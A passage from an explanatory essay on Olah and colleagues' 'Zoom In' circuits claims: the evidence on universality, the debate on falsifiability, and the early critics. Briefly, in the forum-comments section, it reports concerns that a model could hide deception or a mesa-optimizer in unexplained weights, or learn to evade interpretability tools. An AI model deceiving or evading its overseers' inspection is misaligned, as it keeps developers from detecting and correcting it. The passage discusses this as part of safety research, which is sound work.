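F(left) − F(right) + C(right) − C(left).

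A uniformly fine or uniformly coarse image gives zero. The other detectors use the same two ingredients at different angles.

The same article found such detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the weights into these detectors again separated into a fine and a coarse component. This provides some of the evidence the essay called for, because it compares weights as well as features. But it covers only one simple feature and its immediate inputs, in convolutional networks trained on photographs. The evidence was weaker in a version of AlexNet trained on places, where the article reports only "candidate" detectors.

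### Networks that learn the same sum differently

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks allow a stricter test, since researchers can try to work out the whole algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used tasks from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group. The networks were trained to take two operations from a group and output the result of combining them.

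The simplest case is addition on a clock face with n hours, known as modular addition. On an ordinary clock, 5 + 8 gives 1. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network represents the number a as a rotation by the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Carrying out two rotations in a row adds their angles. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

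which is highest when c is the correct sum. With n = 113 there are 56 frequencies to choose from, and any one of them picks out the right answer. A network can add up the scores for several frequencies to make the right answer stand out more. For other groups, families of matrices replace the rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, using four random seeds (sets of starting weights) for each, and ran another 50 seeds on the five-card shuffles. They concluded that every network used this general method. But which families of matrices a network relied on, and how many, varied from seed to seed, even with the same architecture and data. They called this evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against "strong" universality, in which they share particular features and circuits.

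Other studies soon cast doubt even on the shared method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that another group found a different mechanism in networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions. Others found two circuits for modular addition, nicknamed the clock and the pizza. The clock adds the two angles, while the pizza averages two points on a circle. Some networks contained both.

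McCracken and colleagues argue that these are all versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron fires for a set of candidate answers that share roughly the same remainder, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. They tested this on networks of one to four layers, with many different values of n, and the description held up well for modular addition. They conjecture that it also applies to groups in general.

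This keeps the universality claim by describing the networks more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to a standard search algorithm, which programmers can write with different data structures. The comparison seems right, but it raises a problem for the approach in "Zoom In", because someone who works out an algorithm from the weights is studying the implementation, which is the part that differs between networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), which also found a shared geometry across modular-addition networks, concludes only that the universality hypothesis may be true after all.

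### Retraining a language model

Some components seem to recur across language models. The best-known are induction heads, which researchers described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the next word will be the one that followed it then.

Single neurons recur much less. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Networks this similar should be the most likely to share neurons. For each neuron, they looked for the best match in every other version by correlating activations over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation that randomly mixed neurons would give, and counted a neuron as universal if the remainder averaged more than 0.5. In one medium-sized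 model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) passed. In a small model, 4.16 per cent did.

The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. Some fired for a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly raises the model's loss, and that over 80 per cent of them stay universal at later stages of training.

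Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose the threshold, and a different one would give a different percentage. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a periodic table of neurons. Cammarata's 2026 audits found most neurons in a much newer model easy to interpret. The models are too different to combine the results directly, but if both patterns held in the same model, its neurons would be mostly easy to interpret and also mostly unique to it, much as each imagined species had its own organelles.

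Features might recur even where neurons don't, because two models can spread the same feature over their neurons in different ways. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models trained from different seeds learn the same arrangement of feature directions, but that the directions match only after one model's space is rotated onto the other's. Experiments on toy models and on Pythia-70m, a small language model, were consistent with this. The result would be mixed news for circuits research, because the paper also predicts that tools based on activations will transfer between models better than tools based on weights.

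When researchers compare features instead of neurons, the result also depends on the tool that finds the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders for Gemini, Google's model, from different seeds. With 512 features, 91.8 per cent had a match in the retrained autoencoder, but with 32,768 features, only 54.5 per cent did. Only the autoencoder had changed, so when a feature fails to reappear in a second model, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than a difference between the models.

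### From networks to brains

Looser measures of similarity give more support to the claim that features recur across networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys findings of similar representations across different starting weights, architectures and datasets, and even between vision and language models. One explanation is that networks mostly reflect the structure of their data. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how far the dimensions of a network's representation recur across 162 trained vision models. The average score was 0.196, compared with 0.031 for a baseline without learning. Higher scores also correlated with a better fit to activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects (r = 0.74), while untrained networks showed almost no such correlation (r = 0.06).

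These similarities are between whole representations, but "Zoom In" described a more specific kind of evidence. If researchers discovered a feature in an artificial network and then found it in a brain, where nobody had known of it, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors couldn't provide this evidence because neuroscientists already believed that brains had them. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

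Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something that looks a lot like them. They showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response and used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while still exciting the neuron strongly, much as in the 2017 work on feature visualization. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded about 75 per cent as strongly as they did to their single best image, not far below the 85 per cent the network had predicted.

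The images showed that many neurons divide their part of the visual field in two. One part must contain a fixed pattern, while the other can contain almost any patch of a certain texture. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77 per cent preferred finer detail in the texture part, and about 5 per cent preferred the opposite. In simulations with artificial stripes in place of objects and backgrounds, almost all of these neurons responded most to a boundary, and for 39 per cent that boundary was a difference in fineness alone.

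Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. It is the best evidence so far that such a feature exists outside those networks, but it isn't a successful prediction, because the study was exploratory and the parallel appears in its discussion section, not as a hypothesis to be tested. The match is also incomplete, because the mouse neurons tolerate different patches of texture, which isn't part of the Circuits thread's definition of its detectors. A 2025 preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, went further and suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits that sentence.

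Brains and convolutional networks aren't fully independent either, since theories of the visual cortex inspired the networks' design. A more direct test would show both the same artificial images, varying the angle of the boundary and the difference in fineness across it, and compare their responses. The Circuits thread has published such measurements for InceptionV1.

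## Can such claims be tested, and how did the first readers respond?

Researchers can test a claim about a neural network only if they agree on what would count as evidence against it. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability researchers had no such agreement in 2020. They drew on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, after Tom McGrath of DeepMind pointed out that it fitted well. Kuhn distinguishes "normal science", in which a community shares a paradigm, from "extraordinary science", in which the community has never had a paradigm or has begun to lose the one it had. Extraordinary science is undesirable because researchers struggle to be productive in it.

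"Zoom In" describes interpretability as a field that did not yet have a paradigm. Researchers disagreed about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge the results. The paper quotes the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

### Useful or true

Some researchers, especially those from deep learning, wanted to judge the work with a benchmark that measures how effective each interpretability method is. Others, from human-computer interaction, preferred user studies, which test whether an explanation helps people do a task.

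Both standards mostly measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed a third, taken from natural science: whether researchers are learning true statements. They would study a network somewhat as a biologist studies an organism, make empirical claims about it, and require those claims to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong.

An explanation can do well in a user study and still be false. Someone who mistakes a fur detector for a dog detector would score well in a study that used only photographs of dogs, but the detector would also respond to a fur coat, which would refute the explanation.

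Olah and colleagues suspected that few people worked this way because it's very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, or even to decide which statements about it would be interesting. Circuits are small enough to avoid this difficulty. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

### What an edited weight can refute

Take again the invented curve detector, which stayed silent for a straight line because the total was 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.7 = −0.05. Someone who thinks the small negative weights keep it silent must predict that it will fire for the line once those weights are zero. The new total is

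2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1,

so it does fire, though weakly, while its response to the arc stays at 1.3. A total below zero would have refuted the explanation.

No experiment was needed here, and Olah and colleagues point out that for small enough circuits, such statements become questions of mathematical reasoning. But the sum doesn't depend on what the earlier neuron detects. If that neuron responds to something other than curves, the arithmetic is still right but the prediction about photographs fails. Experiments therefore have to test the meanings attached to the neurons.

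Olah and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of this rigour, which is that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a model's behaviour. They hoped, but didn't demonstrate, that with enough effort people could break the large statements down into small ones, and that circuits might then serve as a foundation for the rest of interpretability. Even in the curve detectors they left many small weights unexplained, and the effects of such weights might add up across a whole network.

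A failed prediction would also refute only the account of one circuit, not the general claim that people can understand circuits. Even many failed predictions probably wouldn't refute that claim.

Later researchers tried to define circuits more precisely. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) lists three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs as well alone as the full model does, removing it destroys the model's ability to do the task, and it has no redundant connections. The dog-head circuit in "Zoom In" would probably fail the second test, because more direct connections bypass its left and right pathways and might still let the network recognize dogs without them.

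### The tests of June 2020

Three months after the essay, Olah gave a talk at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. In his slides he asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and answered with two experiments. Olah reported in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that in the first, the group removed the detector for a head and neck facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. The essay had called for this kind of prediction. Because it concerns the network's final answers, it goes a little way towards connecting a claim about a circuit to the network's behaviour. To be convincing, the result needs to be compared with what happened to animals facing left and with what happens when one removes another neuron that fires about as often.

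The second experiment was the handmade version of the curve detectors, which the essay had only mentioned. The group wrote a small Python program that filled in around 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later compared the two versions on artificial curves and found that the handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade network didn't handle colours and textures as the original does, so the group had reproduced only the core of the algorithm.

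Symmetry made such a large reconstruction manageable, because someone who works out the weights for one orientation can rotate them to get the others. Circuits without this symmetry would take far more work per neuron.

Olah also said that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. If "early vision" means the five earliest layers, which have 1,056 neurons, then the group understood about 850 neurons there and about 2,150 of the other 9,000 or so, or about a quarter. The group was judging its own understanding, and the figures are for neurons, not the connections between them.

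In his slides, Olah states that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and he sets fully understanding one as a challenge, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate. He also raises the possibility of "hidden features" that nobody notices because each is only ever a small part of many neurons. Some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features, which counts against reading the first claim as a claim about every network.

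### A warm welcome, with doubts

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the essay on the AI Alignment Forum the day it came out. Hubinger had already written about Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do. The new post praised the three claims as concrete and testable. Hubinger argued that other researchers could build on them, because once it is established that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, finding a new circuit becomes a legitimate piece of science. The comments under the post were mostly about whether networks do contain such features and circuits, and how much would follow if they do.

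One commenter worried that people would become very good at telling stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights while the other 5 per cent hid something important, such as deception or a mesa-optimizer (a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the one its developers intended). The first person to reply said that the essay was about a scientific question and wasn't aimed directly at that danger, but also proposed a test. If people understand the algorithms in 95 per cent of a network, they can rewrite those algorithms from scratch, discard the rest and measure how much performance drops. A large drop would count against the method even as pure science.

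This is a good test because it could show that the claim "we understand most of it" is wrong. It also applies to a whole network, for which the essay offered only a hope. Building the curve detectors by hand was a small version of the test. But the group understood only 3,000 of 10,000 neurons, so it was a long way from being able to try the test on all of InceptionV1.

Another commenter suggested training networks to be more interpretable, until the unexplained part shrank to perhaps 0.1 per cent and people could safely remove it. A third argued that something as large as deception was unlikely to end up in the unexplained 5 per cent unless the model hid it there on purpose, so developers could use their partial understanding during training to stop the model from becoming deceptive. The same commenter conceded that training against interpretability tools might teach a model to evade them.

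One commenter didn't accept that hiding takes intent, and pointed to research on adversarial examples, which suggests that networks by default use patterns people can't perceive. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on whether this also happens with "really big stuff".

A different objection was based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid switches on or off according to its neighbours. A cell's next state is trivial to predict, but predicting whether it will be on a million steps after a random start seems to require running the whole simulation. If neural networks are like this, someone could understand every part of a network and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

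The main reply conceded that some computations probably can't be interpreted, such as SHA-256, a function that scrambles data for cryptography. But it argued that the physical world contains large structures that recur and behave alike, such as trees and cars, and that a network trained on the world may come to reflect them. The Game of Life has no such link to the world. Another commenter added that even the Game of Life has many stable patterns that help with prediction, and a further reply cited Hashlife, an algorithm that uses the game's redundancy to run it much faster.

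The reply is a reason to expect some structure in trained networks. It doesn't show that the structure lies in neurons and small circuits. It also doesn't show that knowledge of the parts adds up to knowledge of the whole, which is what the objection was about.

One commenter, who hadn't yet read the essay, thought the success of very deep networks with residual connections counted against its claims, because such networks seem to "massage" their data gradually instead of following steps a person could recognize. The evidence so far mostly suggests otherwise. The essay reported curve detectors in a residual network, and in Cammarata's 2026 retraining experiments the design with residual connections was the easier one to read.

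Outside AI safety, *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, an item in the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed, presented the essay as an attempt to turn interpretability into a natural science. It said the first two claims had "substantive evidence" but did not say this of the third. By the time of the CVPR talk, the project's open Slack channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and around ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits. The channel had more than 600 members by January 2021.

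### The charge of relying on intuition

In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook, criticized work of this kind by the essay's own standard of falsifiability. Their paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that a striking picture produces a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They borrowed the example of a neuron that responds most strongly to images of random static. An optimization method meant to show what the neuron responds to may instead produce a plain grey square.

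They listed "Zoom In" among works whose claims rest solely on visualization or other qualitative properties. That seems unfair in the case of the curve detectors, since three of the seven arguments for them come from weights. But the essay only summarized this evidence, and the full account of the handmade circuit appeared three months after their paper.

Their example of a "very weak" hypothesis is closer to the essay's first claim: "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function." They objected that "foundation" is too vague for anyone to say what its absence would look like. The essay's claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks has the same fault.

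Leavitt and Morcos then showed how to strengthen such a hypothesis. A better version predicts that switching off neurons selective for a feature will reduce accuracy. Their strong version also predicts where accuracy will drop and by how much. Removing curve-selective neurons should harm the recognition of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The strong version also includes an alternative hypothesis, that networks rely more on combinations of neurons. In that case, switching off a direction that represents curves should do more damage than switching off single neurons. Olah's test with the right-facing detector meets part of this standard, since it predicted which images the network would recognize less well, but it did not include an alternative hypothesis.

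They also cited experiments suggesting that easily understood neurons may not matter much. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues switched off single neurons and found that highly selective ones were no more important than confusing ones. But this test is limited because the rest of the network learned to work with the missing neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The networks could largely do without it, and sometimes performed better.

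The experiments measured class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies between classes such as "Labrador retriever" and "fireboat". A curve detector fires for curves in both dogs and boats, so it could score low on this measure and still have a clear meaning. The experiments are strong evidence against treating neurons as detectors for whole classes, but much weaker evidence about features in the essay's sense.

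Mechanistic work has since moved part of the way towards the falsifiable hypotheses Leavitt and Morcos asked for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that the field's hypotheses now range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It says a properly falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success.

### Do the pictures help people?

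The same month, researchers in Tübingen tested feature visualization with a user study, one of the two standards that "Zoom In" had set aside. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied the 2017 method to InceptionV1. They showed participants reference images for a unit of the network, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more.

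In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimized images as references and 92 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also more confident with the photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap under the same conditions was wider, at 72 against 91 per cent. People with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople, and units that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

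Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. That's reasonable, but the task didn't test the supposed main strength of optimized images, which is separating a cause from things that merely accompany it.

Reviewers and audiences raised related points, and the team designed a second study around them. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each, with a square patch covering a different place in each version. One patch was placed to keep the activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. People had to choose the version that activated the unit more, which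 they should be able to do if they know what causes the unit to fire.

| Reference images shown | Correct choices by crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

The study tested 323 crowdworkers. Any kind of reference image helped them a little, and optimized images had no significant advantage over the others. A simple rule, choosing the version that leaves the main object uncovered, was right 63 per cent of the time without any reference images. The two first authors also took the test and did only one to six percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

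These results weaken one argument for the first claim. Olah and colleagues had considered feature visualization combined with photographs strong evidence of what a neuron detects, but in this test the two together were no better than photographs alone. Covering a square patch is a crude intervention, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged, and a finer one might show an advantage that theirs missed. The results don't refute any of the three claims, since a neuron can have a clear meaning that people fail to grasp from nine pictures in a few seconds.

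### The group's answer and the missing commentaries

The group answered doubts of this kind mainly with more detailed work on the same neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up in the Circuits thread, argues that curves cause these neurons to fire, that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve regardless of colour, brightness or texture, and that they have no meaningful secondary function. The last point goes further than "Zoom In", which had left room for a rare second cause. The article describes the neurons' weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of the method the network uses to detect curves. Its evidence includes artificial test images and a classification of photographs at different levels of activation, which answers the complaint about relying on a few striking pictures, but only for one family of neurons.

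Relations with the critics seem to have been friendly. Borowski and colleagues thank Olah for clarifications on the Distill Slack, and Zimmermann and colleagues thank Schubert for technical details.

But the critical commentaries that the Circuits thread had invited never appeared in it. Distill's page for the thread lists nine articles and no commentary, followed by a notice that readers can expect critical comments. The nine people it credits as participants include the essay's six authors and none of these critics.
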